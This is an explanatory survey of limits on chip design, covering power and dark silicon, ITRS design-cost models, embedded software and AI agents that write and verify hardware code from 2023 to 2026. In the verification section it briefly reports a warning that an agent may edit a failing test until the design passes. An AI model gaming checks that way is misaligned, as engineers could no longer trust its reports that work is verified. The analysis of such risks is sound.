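If voltage no longer falls, but each generation doubles the number of transistors and cuts each transistor's capacitance by 30%, running the whole chip at the same clock frequency takes 1.4 times as much power each generation. With the same cooling, about 70% of the chip can run at full speed after one generation and about a quarter after four. Engineers call the rest dark silicon. By 2011 several research groups had projected that between 50% and 80% of a chip might be dark at 8 nm, depending on its architecture, cooling and workload.

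Power limits keep a chip from running all its logic at full speed, but the resulting dark silicon can seem less wasteful in light of how chips are designed. Critics object that designers never meant every transistor to switch at full speed. ITRS assumed an activity of 10% for logic and 0.4% for memory, so a larger cache adds little dynamic power. Designers can also run the whole chip more slowly at a lower voltage, or fill the area with specialized circuits that are usually off. A video decoder may be idle most of the day and still save energy when it runs. ITRS estimated that circuits built for one function can be up to 10,000 times as efficient as a general-purpose processor.

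AI accelerators are specialized circuits of this kind, but they can rely less on idle area to limit power because training keeps most of their arithmetic units busy. Nvidia rates its H100 accelerator of 2022 at up to 700 W and its B200, sold in 2025, at up to 1,000 W. The number of transistors rose from 80 billion to 208 billion, so power per transistor fell by almost half, but total power still rose. Nvidia cools its racks of 72 such chips with liquid.

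The building's power supply sets a second limit. A data center with 100 megawatts for its accelerators can run 100,000 of them at 1,000 W each. Replacing them with accelerators that do 30% more computation with the same energy would raise the site's output by 30%, while accelerators that are 30% faster but draw 30% more power would leave it unchanged. Efficiency therefore mattered more than the speed of a single chip to operators waiting for larger grid connections in 2025 and 2026.

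### Physics, clock speeds and design tools

Power became a limit because smaller transistors no longer brought the power savings that designers had relied on, not because design tools got faster. Transistors leak just as much whether engineers draw the gates by hand or synthesize them. If power had become the limiting stage only because other stages sped up, as in Amdahl's law, the hours spent on it would have stayed the same, but they grew. A faster design process would not have saved Tejas either, if the finished chip ran too hot to sell.

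Designers made the power problem arrive sooner by raising clock frequencies faster than transistors improved. Otherwise, power would have grown by a factor of about 1.4 per generation instead of doubling, and an eightfold increase would have taken six generations instead of three. Tools probably contributed too, by making it practical to fill each new chip with logic, but neither designers nor tools could have kept the voltage falling.

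Unlike a slow stage of design, power limits what the chip can do. It affects the schedule only through the extra work it creates in verification, timing and layout. In 2001 ITRS named both productivity and power as challenges across all of design, but ranked productivity as by far the more critical.

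## Design cost from 1990: hardware productivity rises and embedded software takes a growing share

ITRS backed its ranking with a model of what a chip costs to design, which it introduced in 2001 and updated for a decade. ITRS called the cost of design the greatest threat to the continuation of its roadmap in 2001, ITRS (2003) repeated the warning, and the editions of 2007, 2009 and 2011 kept it almost word for word. In 2001 the one-off costs of manufacturing a new chip, mainly for the masks that print its layers, were just reaching a million dollars, while design routinely cost tens of millions. Manufacturing took a predictable number of weeks, but design and verification took months or years, and companies could not predict how long.

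### From gates per designer-year to dollars

The model measures productivity in gates per designer-year, the number of logic gates that one engineer completes in a year. Dividing the size of the chip by this number gives the labor in designer-years, and multiplying the labor by the price of an engineer gives the cost:

design cost = (gates in the chip / gates per designer-year) × (yearly cost of an engineer + yearly cost of the engineer's tools)

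The research firm Gartner/Dataquest supplied the productivity figures at ITRS's request and put 1990 productivity at 4,000 gates. ITRS assumed that an engineer's salary and overhead cost $181,568 that year and rose by 5% a year, and that the engineer's design software cost $99,301 and rose by 3.9% a year.

By 2001 these assumptions give about $311,000 a year for each engineer and $151,000 for the engineer's tools. ITRS applied the model to a hypothetical organizer chip with 3 million logic gates, which it also used for its power targets. At the 2001 productivity of 91,000 gates per designer-year, the chip takes 33 designer-years and costs about $15.2 million, compared with ITRS's published figure of $15.1 million. At the 1990 productivity it would take 750 designer-years, and ITRS put the cost at $342.4 million.

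The second figure is nearly 23 times the first because 91,000 is nearly 23 times 4,000. Salaries and tool prices cancel out, so the claimed benefit of better tools depends entirely on the productivity figures. No company actually saved $327 million, because hardly anyone would have spent 750 designer-years on a chip for a handheld organizer. ITRS expected that without better tools, companies would have to settle for less valuable chips.

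Kahng, who co-chaired the ITRS working group, writes in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* that the group also wanted to put a number on the value of design technology because tool vendors' revenues and academic research funding had stagnated. Kahng describes part of the group's work as advocacy.

### Reuse as the largest step

| Year | Improvement | Gates per designer-year | Gain |
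|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | RTL methodology | 4,000 | |
| 1993 | In-house placement and routing | 5,550 | 39% |
| 1995 | "Tall-thin engineer" | 9,090 | 64% |
| 1997 | Reuse of small blocks | 40,000 | 340% |
| 1999 | Reuse of large blocks | 56,000 | 39% |
| 2001 | Integrated implementation tools | 91,000 | 64% |
| 2003 (forecast) | Intelligent testbench | 125,000 | 38% |
| 2005 (forecast) | Electronic system-level design | 200,000 | 60% |

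With in-house placement and routing, design teams ran the layout software themselves instead of leaving layout to the chipmaker. A tall-thin engineer takes a block from RTL to final layout. ITRS lists the tall-thin engineer as a design technology, although it is a change in how work is divided. The integrated tools of 2001 are the combined suites that vendors developed in response to the timing closure problem. An intelligent testbench would divide a design into blocks, run suitable verification tools on each and track coverage. Electronic system-level design would let engineers describe hardware and software together, at a level above RTL.

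The largest productivity gain by far came from reusing small blocks of 2,500 to 74,999 gates, which designers took from earlier projects or bought. Together with the reuse of large blocks, this multiplied productivity by 6.1. The other three improvements up to 2001 multiplied it by a combined 3.7.

Reuse raises gates per designer-year because the model counts copied gates as if the team had designed them, whereas a faster tool raises it by speeding up design. A team that copied 77% of its gates with no effort and designed the rest at its old speed would show the same 4.4-fold gain as the 1997 entry. The figure therefore measures how much chip a team delivers, not how fast it designs new logic. A team that reuses blocks must still connect them and check them together.

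The three reuse steps listed in Electronic Design's *Virtualization Innovations Drive Cost Optimization* together raise productivity 18-fold, and the six tool steps raise it 14-fold, though some of the steps were still forecasts. The article shows a much larger lead for reuse, a 580% improvement against 336% for tool-supported methods, because it adds the percentages, whereas successive gains multiply.

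### How reliable are the productivity figures?

According to ITRS, in-house placement and routing and the reuse of large blocks each raised hardware design productivity by 38.9%, and tall-thin engineers and integrated tools each raised it by 63.6%. Separate measurements of such different changes would be unlikely to match to a tenth of a percent, so the figures are probably expert judgments or calibrations against a few projects.

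Later ITRS editions presented the forecasts for 2003 and 2005 as history, with the same productivity figures but different technologies. For 2003, the 2007 edition replaced the intelligent testbench with a suite of RTL verification tools, kept productivity at 125,000 gates, and postponed the testbench to 2011. The 2005 entry became "transactional modeling", still with a 60% gain and 200,000 gates. By the 2011 edition, the intelligent testbench had moved to 2012.

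For 1999, a Japanese roadmap group estimated 360,000 gates per designer-year for new logic and 720,000 for reused logic, more than 6 and 12 times Gartner/Dataquest's 56,000. At those rates the organizer chip would take about eight designer-years and cost $3.8 million with new logic, or four designer-years and $1.9 million with reused logic. ITRS argued that the tools' benefit would then be even larger than it had calculated. This is true only if the Japanese method would also have given 4,000 gates for 1990. If the group counted fewer people per project, for example by leaving out verification engineers, its 1990 figure would have been higher too, and the benefit might be no larger.

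### The design productivity gap

ITRS used the term "design productivity gap" to mean that the number of available transistors was growing faster than designers' ability to use them. In 2005, ITRS listed productivity first among the overall design challenges. The 2001 edition cites earlier editions for the gap but gives no source for its growth rates.

The best-known version of the chart dates from the late 1990s and is usually credited to SEMATECH, a research consortium of chipmakers. It shows transistors per chip growing by 58% a year, or fourfold every three years, and productivity growing by 21% a year. The 41% from Kahng et al. corresponds to a doubling every two years. Both transistor growth rates are versions of Moore's law, so the transistor side of the gap comes from assumptions about the pace of manufacturing. The 21% productivity rate has much less support, and ITRS's own cost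 model gives 33% a year for 1990 to 2001.

| Growth in transistors | Growth in productivity | Extra designers needed each year | Team after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 21% | 31% | 14 times as large |
| 41% | 21% | 17% | 4.6 times as large |
| 41% | 33% | 6% | 1.8 times as large |

The first pair of rates implies that companies would soon have run out of engineers, while the last pair implies that a growing industry could have coped by hiring. There is good evidence that a gap existed, but its size depends on a productivity rate that nobody measured consistently.

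ITRS turned the gap into targets for a team of ten.

| Year | Design cycle (months) | Million logic transistors per designer-year |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12 | 1.2 |
| 2004 | 12 | 2.6 |
| 2007 | 11 | 5.9 |
| 2010 | 11 | 13.5 |
| 2013 | 10 | 37.4 |
| 2016 | 9 | 117.3 |

ITRS called for design productivity to rise 98-fold from 2001 to 2016, while the design cycle shrank by only a quarter, from twelve months to nine. A team of ten would complete 12 million transistors per cycle in 2001 and about 880 million in 2016. The 2001 figure exactly matches the organizer chip's 3 million gates at four transistors per gate, so ITRS evidently started from the chip it wanted and calculated how fast ten people would have to work. Like Gustafson's scientists, it planned to use nearly all of the gain for a larger job, in this case designing larger chips.

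The targets also differ from the cost model in the same chapter, which gives 33 designer-years for the organizer chip instead of ten. Kahng notes that Japanese contributors were responsible for the system-on-chip models, and the Japanese productivity figures were higher, which may explain the difference. Foster's later surveys suggest that a team of ten designers was realistic, but the average project also had about as many verification engineers.

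By 2013, ITRS's *System Drivers Summary* opened with a "design capability gap", which Kahng describes in *Lithography-Induced Limits to Scaling of Design Quality*. Transistor density in products doubled with each manufacturing generation until about 2007, then grew only 1.6-fold per generation, although the printed features kept shrinking as planned. After three generations at that rate, a chip holds about half the transistors that the manufacturing process should allow.

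Kahng traces the missing transistors to safety margins in cell libraries and timing analysis, reliability rules, layout restrictions, and placement and routing tools that leave space unused. He thinks weaknesses in design methods may well outweigh the effects of lithography. Hiring more designers would not have closed this gap, because the loss comes from rules and tools they all use.

The model for whole chips also became harder to justify. ITRS editions from 1998 to 2013 had used chip measures such as transistor density and number of cores, but in 2015 ITRS wrote that phones and data centers required a roadmap for whole systems. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems then replaced ITRS.

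### Software enters the cost chart

The 2001 edition mentioned software costs but left them out of the model. By 2007 ITRS had added the cost of the software that makes a chip usable and replaced the organizer with a "consumer portable" chip, the kind used in phones.

| Edition | Logic gates (millions) | Hardware ($ millions) | Software ($ millions) | Hardware without the new tools and methods ($ millions) |
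|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 3 | 15.1 | Not included | 342 |
| 2007 | 17 | 15.5 | 24.0 | About 900 |
| 2009 | 31.6 | 15.7 | 29.6 | About 1,800 |
| 2011 | 48.9 | 25.7 | 14.1 | 7,708 |

Between 2001 and 2009 the model chip grew more than tenfold, while its hardware design cost barely changed. The 2007 edition of ITRS states that software cost more than hardware "for the first time in the history of SOC design". By 2009, according to ITRS, software made up 65% of the total design cost, so even free hardware design would have cut the total by only 35%.

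The last column more than quadrupled from 2009 to 2011, while the number of gates rose by 55%. The 2011 edition also counted two more years of improvements, including one that doubled productivity. The well-known $7.7 billion figure is easy to misuse. Semiconductor Engineering's *Avoiding A $7.7B Chip Design Cost* compares it with a design cost of about $40 million, but the $40 million includes software, while the $7.7 billion covers only hardware.

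To estimate software cost, ITRS measured programmers' productivity in the same unit as hardware designers', gates per designer-year. A programmer's productivity is the number of gates for which they can supply the software in a year. This assumes that software grows in proportion to the number of gates, which is doubtful because doubling a chip's cache adds many gates but hardly any software.

The 2011 edition lists both productivities side by side.

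| Year | Hardware (thousand gates per designer-year) | Software (thousand gates per designer-year) | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 125 | 87 | RTL verification tools |
| 2005 | 200 | 250 | Transactional modeling |
| 2007 | 600 | 323 | Reuse of blocks above a million gates |
| 2009 | 1,200 | 646 | Many identical processor cores |
| 2011 | 1,200 | 2,584 | Software virtual prototype |

In the model, software became the larger cost because hardware design got cheaper, as in Amdahl's arithmetic. In 2007, reuse of very large blocks tripled hardware productivity, while software productivity rose by only 29%. Without this step, hardware would have cost about $46 million that year and software about $31 million. The table suggests that software had already taken more engineer-years than hardware in 2003, so whether 2007 was the "first time" depends partly on when ITRS began counting.

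Software cost fell below hardware cost again in 2011 for a similar reason. In 2009, ITRS forecast a software cost of $56.4 million for 2011. The 2011 edition gives $14.1 million, exactly a quarter of that. The whole difference comes from one entry in the table, which credits the software virtual prototype with making programmers four times as productive.

### Why software waits for the chip

A driver is a program that operates one part of a chip. A driver for a camera interface writes settings into control registers, waits for a signal that a picture has arrived and copies the data to memory. A programmer can write this code from the specification but can test it only on the chip or something that behaves like it. If the specification omits the short pause the interface needs after a reset, the programmer finds out only by running the code.

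RTL simulation is too slow to run most software. The speeds below are illustrative round numbers. The example is starting an operating system, which is assumed to take 10 billion clock cycles.

| Where the software runs | Available | Cycles per second | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTL simulation | Once the RTL exists | 1,000 | 116 days |
| Emulator | Once the RTL is largely complete | 1 million | 2.8 hours |
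| Virtual prototype | Before the RTL | 100 million | 100 seconds |
| Finished chip | After manufacture | 1 billion | 10 seconds |

A virtual prototype is a program that imitates the parts of a chip that software uses directly, namely its processor instructions, memory addresses and control registers. It is fast because it leaves out the gates and most of the timing, but code that works on it may fail on the chip because a signal arrives later than the model predicted. Any mistake in the model also misleads programmers. An emulator avoids such mistakes by running the actual RTL, but it is slower, expensive and available only later in the project.

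In a hypothetical project, the hardware team needs 12 months to reach tapeout and the factory needs 3 more to make the chip. The programmers have 10 months of work, the last 2 of which require the real chip. If they start when the chip arrives, the product is ready after 25 months. If they get a virtual prototype after 5 months, they finish the first 8 months of work after 13 months, wait 2 months for the chip and complete the product after 17 months. This saves 8 months, although the programmers do the same amount of work.

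The hardware now determines when the product is finished, so if the chip is three months late, the product is too, and the programmers have to wait. Electronic Design cites an estimate by the research firm IBS that a three-month hardware delay directly costs $12.5 million when 200 engineers are writing software, or 50 engineer-years at $250,000 each. IBS estimates that the lost revenue is far higher, up to hundreds of millions of dollars.

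ITRS describes the virtual prototype as a way to develop software before the silicon is complete, which saves months, but its model counts the fourfold gain as a saving in labor. Virtual prototypes do save some labor, because a programmer can stop the whole simulated chip and inspect any register, which is hard to do on real silicon. ITRS gives no measurement to support a factor of four, though, and a project can get most of the benefit as a shorter schedule, with no fall in programming cost.

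Virtual prototyping was about a decade old when it became practical for most companies. According to Electronic Design, early suppliers each used their own type of model, which did not work with other suppliers' simulators, and by 2006 they had sold to most customers willing to accept this. Synopsys donated some of its technology to an industry group in 2007, and the common standard TLM-2.0 followed. Virtual prototypes can also replace some of the circuit boards engineers need for development. Electronic Design estimates that this could save up to $5 million of the $7.5 million cost of 5,000 boards at $1,500 each.

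Emulators help later in the project. At a user conference held by Cadence, which sells them, one company's software director reported that its chip was running a basic version of Android 30 minutes after it came back from the factory. He said customers saw a full demonstration after three days, about five times sooner than without emulators. A speaker from Marvell reported that combining emulation with FPGA prototypes let his team develop firmware months earlier than FPGA prototypes alone. Both accounts come from an article in Semiconductor Engineering, whose writer worked on Cadence's products at the time. Neither account includes a comparable project done without emulators.

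Running software early also tests the hardware. If a driver reveals an awkward or incorrect interface, designers can still change the RTL before tapeout. This matters more as failures arise between firmware and hardware, which happened in some cases that Siemens described in 2026.

### Other estimates of design cost

Semico Research's *DAC 2011* (2011) reports growing dissatisfaction with ITRS's cost chart, which conference speakers often showed without explaining its assumptions. Several people had complained that the chart relied on one company's data and showed the cost of a single design. Semico, which sells its own cost studies, accepted the data as accurate but objected to generalizing from one design to the whole industry. Semico asked whether the chip was the company's first on a new manufacturing process, whether it was as large as the process allowed, and how much of its software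 came from earlier products.

ITRS describes the chip as a model with productivity figures from Gartner/Dataquest, so the "single design" was probably never a real chip. The criticism still applies, because the chart cannot show how much costs vary between projects. Semico thought the figures might discourage investors and small companies. Better data were scarce because companies feared competitors would use them to work out how far they could cut their prices.

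Semico's estimates also rose steeply. CDRInfo's *28nm SoC Development Costs Doubled From The 40nm Node* (2013) reports that total costs rose another 48% with the next process after 28 nm. A 20 nm chip selling for $20 would need to sell 9.2 million units, worth about $185 million, to break even. In Semico Research's *Complex SoC Silicon and Software Design Costs Are Skyrocketing*, software is the largest part of the effort, whereas ITRS's 2011 edition put it at 35% of the cost. Whether hardware or software came out larger depended on how much software each source counted and how much credit it gave to virtual prototypes.

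High design cost estimates for a new process mostly apply to the first complex chips on it. According to Design & Reuse's *SoC Silicon and Software Design Cost Analysis*, Semico expected the design cost of an advanced chip that stayed on the 45 nm process to fall by 12.7% a year. At that rate, the cost halves in about five years as engineers learn the process and reuse more of their work.

Forecasts of design costs also depend on whether they assume that tools will keep improving. In 2008, the analyst Gary Smith used ITRS data to warn of half-billion-dollar designs by the mid-2010s, according to Electronic Design. The 2009 ITRS edition assumes that new tools arrive on schedule, and its forecast total never exceeds $106 million. A widely reproduced IBS estimate later put a 5 nm design at about $540 million, but this does not confirm Smith's forecast because IBS and ITRS counted different things.

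### An AI accelerator held back by its software

Software can hold back a chip even after the hardware is finished. AMD released its MI300X accelerator in December 2023 to compete with Nvidia's H100. The MI300X had better specifications, with 192 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80 and about a third more arithmetic per second at the 16-bit precision common in training.

The research firm SemiAnalysis compared the chips for five months and reported in December 2024 that the MI300X did not deliver this advantage in training. The firm's testers found many software bugs and needed fixes from AMD's engineers, while Nvidia's chips worked well with the standard software. Nvidia had been developing its CUDA programming platform since the mid-2000s, and most AI programmers wrote for it first. AMD therefore had to improve the libraries that divide a model's calculations among thousands of arithmetic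 units and among several chips.

A virtual prototype would have helped only partly, because it lets programmers check whether a program runs correctly before the silicon arrives but leaves out most of the timing they need to make it fast. Much of CUDA's advantage also came from years of use by outside developers, which a supplier cannot fit into the months before tapeout. The comparison describes AMD's software in 2024, and AMD has worked on it since.

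### Several limits at once

ITRS reported verification and software as overlapping limits. Its 2001 edition already put software at 80% of the development cost of embedded systems, six years before software overtook hardware in the cost chart. It also reported twice as many verification engineers as designers on microprocessor teams. The 2007, 2009 and 2011 editions describe verification as a bottleneck of "crisis proportions" and, in the same paragraph, embedded software as the most critical challenge to SoC productivity.

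The 80% figure needs the same caution as the claim that verification takes 70% of the effort. ITRS repeated it for ten years without giving a source. The figure also covers the development of a whole embedded system, possibly including applications, while the cost model covers the software that comes with the chip.

Chipmakers moved to several processor cores to limit heat, and this added to the software work. In the model, using many identical cores doubles both hardware and software productivity. But in its text, ITRS links the high cost of software to the spread of such chips, and by 2011 it listed the design of concurrent software, in which several tasks run at once, among its long-term "Grand Challenges".

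The limiting stage also depended on the product. Desktop processor customers already had an operating system and programs, so the processor's maker needed verification engineers most. A company selling a phone chip often had to supply drivers and a working version of Android, so a correct chip could be ready months before anyone could use it.

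## AI agents that write hardware code, 2023 to 2026

Synthesis, layout and verification tools all start from RTL that an engineer has written or reused. Since about 2023, language models have been drafting RTL from plain-English descriptions. By July 2026 the three leading tool vendors had all shown agents that run for long periods on their own, as Burke (2026) reported in *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC*. Drafting RTL now takes little effort, but a team still has to check the draft, fit it into the rest of the chip and get it through layout.

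### From single drafts to agents

VerilogEval, a benchmark from 2023, tested how well models write Verilog, a common language for RTL, by simulating their code and comparing its behavior with a reference. Later benchmarks covered more of an engineer's work. HWE-Bench, for example, tests whether models can fix bugs in existing hardware projects.

An agent is a language model that can run tools and use their output. Suppose an engineer asks one for a buffer that holds eight words of data. The agent writes the RTL and a testbench and compiles both. The compiler reports that two signals have different widths, and the agent corrects the line. Simulation shows that the buffer loses a word when full, so the agent edits the RTL again. Once the tests pass, it runs synthesis, reads the estimated delays and restructures the slowest path. It stops when every check passes or when it reaches its limit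 on time or tool runs.

*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports the most complete run of this kind. Starting from a 219-word requirements document, an agent took several versions of a processor from RTL to final layout in 12 hours. The processor met timing at 1.48 GHz and matched the benchmark score of a low-end Intel laptop chip from 2011. The developers reported these results themselves, and the run produced a layout file, not a manufactured chip.

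Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) described an improved agent that built an AI accelerator in about 80 hours. According to the paper, the first version reasoned poorly about architecture and timing and needed a very precise specification. Someone has to write that specification, and simulation and layout do not reveal requirements the writer forgot.

### Time to an accepted change

In *Between Spark and Silicon*, Wang, an independent researcher, argues that drafting speed is the wrong thing to measure. The paper is a perspective and contains no measured speedups. It proposes measuring the time to an accepted change, from when the request and the list of required checks are ready until every check holds for the new version and the team can accept it. An attempt that never reaches that point counts as a failure, so a team cannot report only its fastest successes.

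In Wang's illustration of Amdahl's formula, drafting a change 20 times faster speeds up the whole change by a factor of only 1.235. An edit can also invalidate earlier checks.

His worked example is a buffer whose receiver signals when it is ready for data. The signal has to reach the sender within one clock cycle, but the path is too slow. An agent can fix the timing by adding a register to the path, but the signal then arrives one cycle late. When the receiver stops, the sender keeps sending for one more cycle, and the buffer loses a word unless it has extra storage. A test in which the receiver never pauses misses this fault. Comparing the old and new designs cycle by cycle doesn't help either, because it would also reject a correct fix that adds a cycle of delay.

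After the edit, the team has to check again that words arrive in order, that none are lost during pauses and that the buffer still passes one word per cycle. It also has to repeat placement and routing, because the old timing report is for the previous layout. A proof about an unrelated decoder stays valid if nothing it depends on has changed.

The length of an edit is a poor predictor of how many checks the team must repeat. A one-line edit can invalidate most of them, and a long rewrite may leave many valid if the interface does not change. Wang illustrates the difference with invented time units.

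| Case | Drafting | Review | Checks | Record-keeping | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 10 | 70 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| Drafting 20× faster, all checks repeated | 1 | 10 | 70 | 0 | 81 | 1.23 |
| Drafting 20× faster, a quarter of the checks repeated | 1 | 10 | 17.5 | 4 | 32.5 | 3.08 |
| Drafting 20× faster, records kept, all checks repeated | 1 | 10 | 70 | 4 | 85 | 1.18 |

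Keeping records of which checks depend on which parts of the design saves time when an edit leaves most checks valid and adds a little time when the edit affects the whole chip. With these figures, repeating fewer checks saves far more time than faster drafting. Agents that ran the checks twice as fast would cut the total to 46 units, a speedup of 2.17, even if they repeated every check and kept no records.

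Faster drafting can also overload the design tools. Suppose an agent produces 30 versions a day, each needing an hour of placement and routing. A company with one license can process only 24 a day, so the queue grows by six each day. Wang therefore wants agents to send only their most promising versions to the expensive tools. Engineers who review the code can be overloaded too, as they can in software.

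### Many users, few connected tools

Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) gives the first industry figures on AI from the survey that Foster started. Of 604 participants, 82.8% used AI in verification beyond evaluations and pilot projects, but only 9.0% said it was broadly integrated across the whole verification flow.

The leading uses were debugging and tracing faults to their causes, generating testbenches and tests, and analyzing coverage. Participants most often reported better productivity and faster debugging. The main barrier was integration with existing tools and working methods, followed by data availability and quality, and by doubts about whether engineers could trust or explain the results. Cost was not among the main barriers.

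The survey counted older machine-learning and optimization methods as AI, so the 82.8% doesn't show how many teams use language models, let alone agents. The benefits are participants' impressions. In the same survey, participants reported first-silicon success for only 5% of chip projects, but teams probably designed most of those chips before agents were available.

Poor integration between tools limits what a team gains from speeding up one step. If a tool finds the cause of a fault in minutes but an engineer still has to collect the logs and copy the result into another tool, that manual work takes as long as before.

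### What the vendors measured

In February 2026 Cadence launched its ChipStack AI Super Agent and claimed up to 10 times higher productivity in writing designs and tests, planning tests and debugging (Cadence, 2026). In the same announcement, Cadence's customer Altera reported about a tenfold reduction in verification effort "in some areas". Another customer, Tenstorrent, which designs processors and AI chips, reported up to a fourfold reduction in verification time on three blocks in a three-month trial. Wang also cites a Cadence claim that one RTL validation loop had shrunk from five weeks to under a day.

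Siemens (2026) announced five agents the same month. They write RTL, check it for coding errors, look for signals that cross unsafely between clock domains, draft verification plans and help trace faults. Engineers review the results. MediaTek, a chip designer, said its engineers had become proficient with the agents within hours, but the announcement gives no measured speedup.

In July Synopsys (2026) claimed that an autonomous verification agent gave up to 50 times faster "time-to-validated RTL" and 20% more coverage. A footnote describes the baseline as traditional workflows without the company's agents, but doesn't give the design size or number of engineers. Customers were still evaluating the product. A day later Synopsys (2026) reported early results from a debugging agent that it had developed with Microsoft and that AMD was using. The reported reduction in the debug cycle was 25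 to 40%, a much smaller gain than the 50-fold claim for the verification agent.

These figures describe parts of a project. The table estimates their effect on a whole project if verification takes half of project time, as in the 2026 survey, and no tasks overlap. The first three rows are based on the generous assumption that the claimed speedup holds for all verification work. The last is based on debugging taking 47% of verification time, its share of engineers' time in the 2022 survey.

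| Vendor or customer figure | Applied to | Speedup of the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| 4× (Tenstorrent) | All verification | 1.60 |
| 10× (Cadence, Altera) | All verification | 1.82 |
| 50× (Synopsys) | All verification | 1.96 |
| 40% shorter (Synopsys) | Debugging | 1.10 |

Making verification 50 times faster instead of 10 times faster adds little, because the other half of the project takes as long as before. A project could gain more than the table shows if agents also sped up that half, and less if verification was not on its critical path.

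### Benchmarks that go beyond the first draft

*CLOSER-Bench* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can move between design stages. It derives three tasks from one specification. In the first, the agent writes RTL from the specification. In the second, it takes correct RTL that misses its physical targets through to layout. The third covers the whole path from specification to layout. An agent that succeeds at the two shorter tasks but fails the long one on the same total budget has trouble moving between stages, for example in recognizing that a routing problem calls for new RTL.

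They have not yet run this comparison. Their results come from a pilot of ten separate tasks, two of which used the same circuit, a converter between data widths. Three agents repaired two faults in the converter's RTL, and each succeeded in both attempts. The agents then had to write a testbench that would catch 17 hidden faults without rejecting the correct design. OpenAI's Codex with the GPT-5.6 model caught all 17 in under 11 minutes. An agent using a model called Big-Pickle caught one in 29 minutes, and one using DeepSeek-V4 wrote a testbench that rejected the correct design. Each agent had only one attempt at the testbench, so the results aren't enough to rank them. They do show that an agent can be good at repairing a circuit and poor at checking it, though Codex did both well.

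*TicTacBench* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested timing closure by giving agents 30 small designs that missed their clock period, along with the timing reports from layout. The agents could change the RTL and estimate the new timing before layout, but only the evaluators could run placement and routing. The best agent, which used GPT-5.4, met the clock period on 16 of the 30 designs (53.3%). Its versions had an area-delay product (area times clock period) 7.18% worse on average than the originals.

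Designs that met timing before layout often failed after it, as they did when synthesis tools relied on wire-load models. None of the eight agents closed timing on a simple add-and-subtract block, although all came within 0.12 ns. Instructions based on standard timing-closure procedure raised the closure rate by 9%, so part of the problem was how the agents worked. Newer models may do better, but an agent that cannot run layout still has to estimate wire delays, and running layout more often takes time. In Zhou and colleagues' trials, a processor of about 27,600 cells took 18 minutes to go through the whole flow.

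### Can agents also relieve verification?

Amdahl's formula predicts a small overall speedup only if no step besides drafting gets faster. Wang accepts that better models may speed up major parts of verification. Agents already write tests, find the causes of faults and run formal tools.

Writing a testbench is harder than writing RTL, according to *Inference-Time Scaling in Agentic Hardware Verification Workflows* (2026). The testbench's parts must fit together, it must follow the communication protocol's signal order, and its tests must reach rare cases. A failure in any of these spoils the testbench. *An Agentic Python Framework for LLM-Driven UVM Testbench Synthesis* (2026) presents a framework that addresses these problems with two feedback loops. The inner loop sorts compiler errors into categories before returning them to the model, and the outer loop compares coverage with a list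 of intended behaviors and requests tests to fill the gaps. In one test on a fairly small circuit, a bridge between two on-chip communication standards, the framework set up a testbench 4.7 times faster than usual, and engineers had to correct about 97 of its 4,623 lines (2.1%).

Agents can also work with formal verification tools. When a design breaks a rule, such a tool returns a counterexample, a sequence of inputs that triggers the failure. In *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification*, Tran (2026) feeds each counterexample to a language model, which edits the RTL until the tool proves the rule or the budget runs out. Tran repaired a real bug in an arithmetic circuit this way and calls the work a feasibility study. In *Agentic AI-based Coverage Closure for Formal Verification*, Pothireddypalli, Raman and colleagues (2026) had agents look for behavior that no formal rule covered and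 write the missing rules. Coverage rose on open-source and internal designs. Three of the four authors work at the chipmaker Infineon.

*Verify the Verifier* (2026) provides the most persuasive evidence that agents can ease the verification bottleneck. Its language model reads the signal records of simulations that have already passed and looks for behavior that contradicts the specification. A formal tool then has to confirm each suspected fault, so confirmation doesn't depend on the model's judgment. In four blocks of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, this method confirmed 41 faults that the testbenches had missed, and the model's search raised no false alarms on the unmodified designs. The weakest step was writing a formal rule that captured the suspicious behavior.

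*DVBench* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole verification job on a larger scale. For each of 95 designs, an agent received a specification and had to produce a list of features, a test plan and a complete testbench. It never saw the RTL, but it could run its testbench on a correct version of the design. The best agent, Codex with GPT-6 Astra, took about 16 minutes per task.

| Requirement | Tasks that met it, out of 95 |
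|---|---|
| Testbench compiles | 95 |
| Testbench accepts the correct design | 90 |
| Model of correct behavior makes no errors | 67 |
| Testbench catches all ten planted faults | 53 |
| Coverage reaches 90% on all four measures | 35 |
| All of the above | 20 |

The agent completed 21% of the tasks, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 completed 17%. But the best agent's testbenches caught 86% of the planted faults on average. Such a testbench could save a lot of time for an engineer who would otherwise start from scratch, a benefit that the 21% success rate doesn't reflect.

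It is harder to know when the testbench is good enough. Of the 35 testbenches with high coverage, ten missed at least one planted fault, so the extra coverage Synopsys claims doesn't by itself show that an agent finds more bugs. One network filter, for example, was designed to accept packets with a certain type number. The agent tested other numbers but none that differed from it only in the last bit, so its testbench passed a filter with an error in that bit.

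Wang warns that an agent may misread a specification and then write tests based on the same misreading. Qian and colleagues' results fit this warning: of the 90 testbenches that accepted the correct design, 26 contained a model of the design's behavior that made mistakes on input sequences the agent had not written. An agent may also edit a failing test until the design passes. Wang would let the agent read but not change the required tests and timing limits, so people would have to write or approve them.

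Real projects are harder than this benchmark in one way, because nobody has a correct version of a new chip to test against. But engineers can correct an agent's plan halfway through, which the benchmark did not allow. The benchmark's main results also compare agents with each other, not with engineers given the same time.

Nobody has yet published the comparison Wang asks for, in which agents draft changes in one group and engineers in the other, with the same sequence of changes, acceptance rules and tools. Wang's argument that the limit moves downstream would fail if the time to an accepted change fell nearly as much as the drafting time, without more work later or weaker checks. The evidence on verification agents comes mostly from single blocks, whereas many failures of finished chips arise between blocks or between hardware and software.

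Manufacturing would still limit the gain from agents. In one of Wang's hypothetical scenarios, agents make RTL work four times faster and verification twice as fast, with smaller gains elsewhere, but the time to a manufactured and tested chip falls only by a factor of 1.47. Avoiding a respin could save more time than any of these speedups, so a slower check might shorten the project if it catches one serious fault. In their 2026 announcements, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens reported neither respins nor the hours engineers spent reviewing the agents' work.

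## AI models that write the code for AI research, 2025 and 2026

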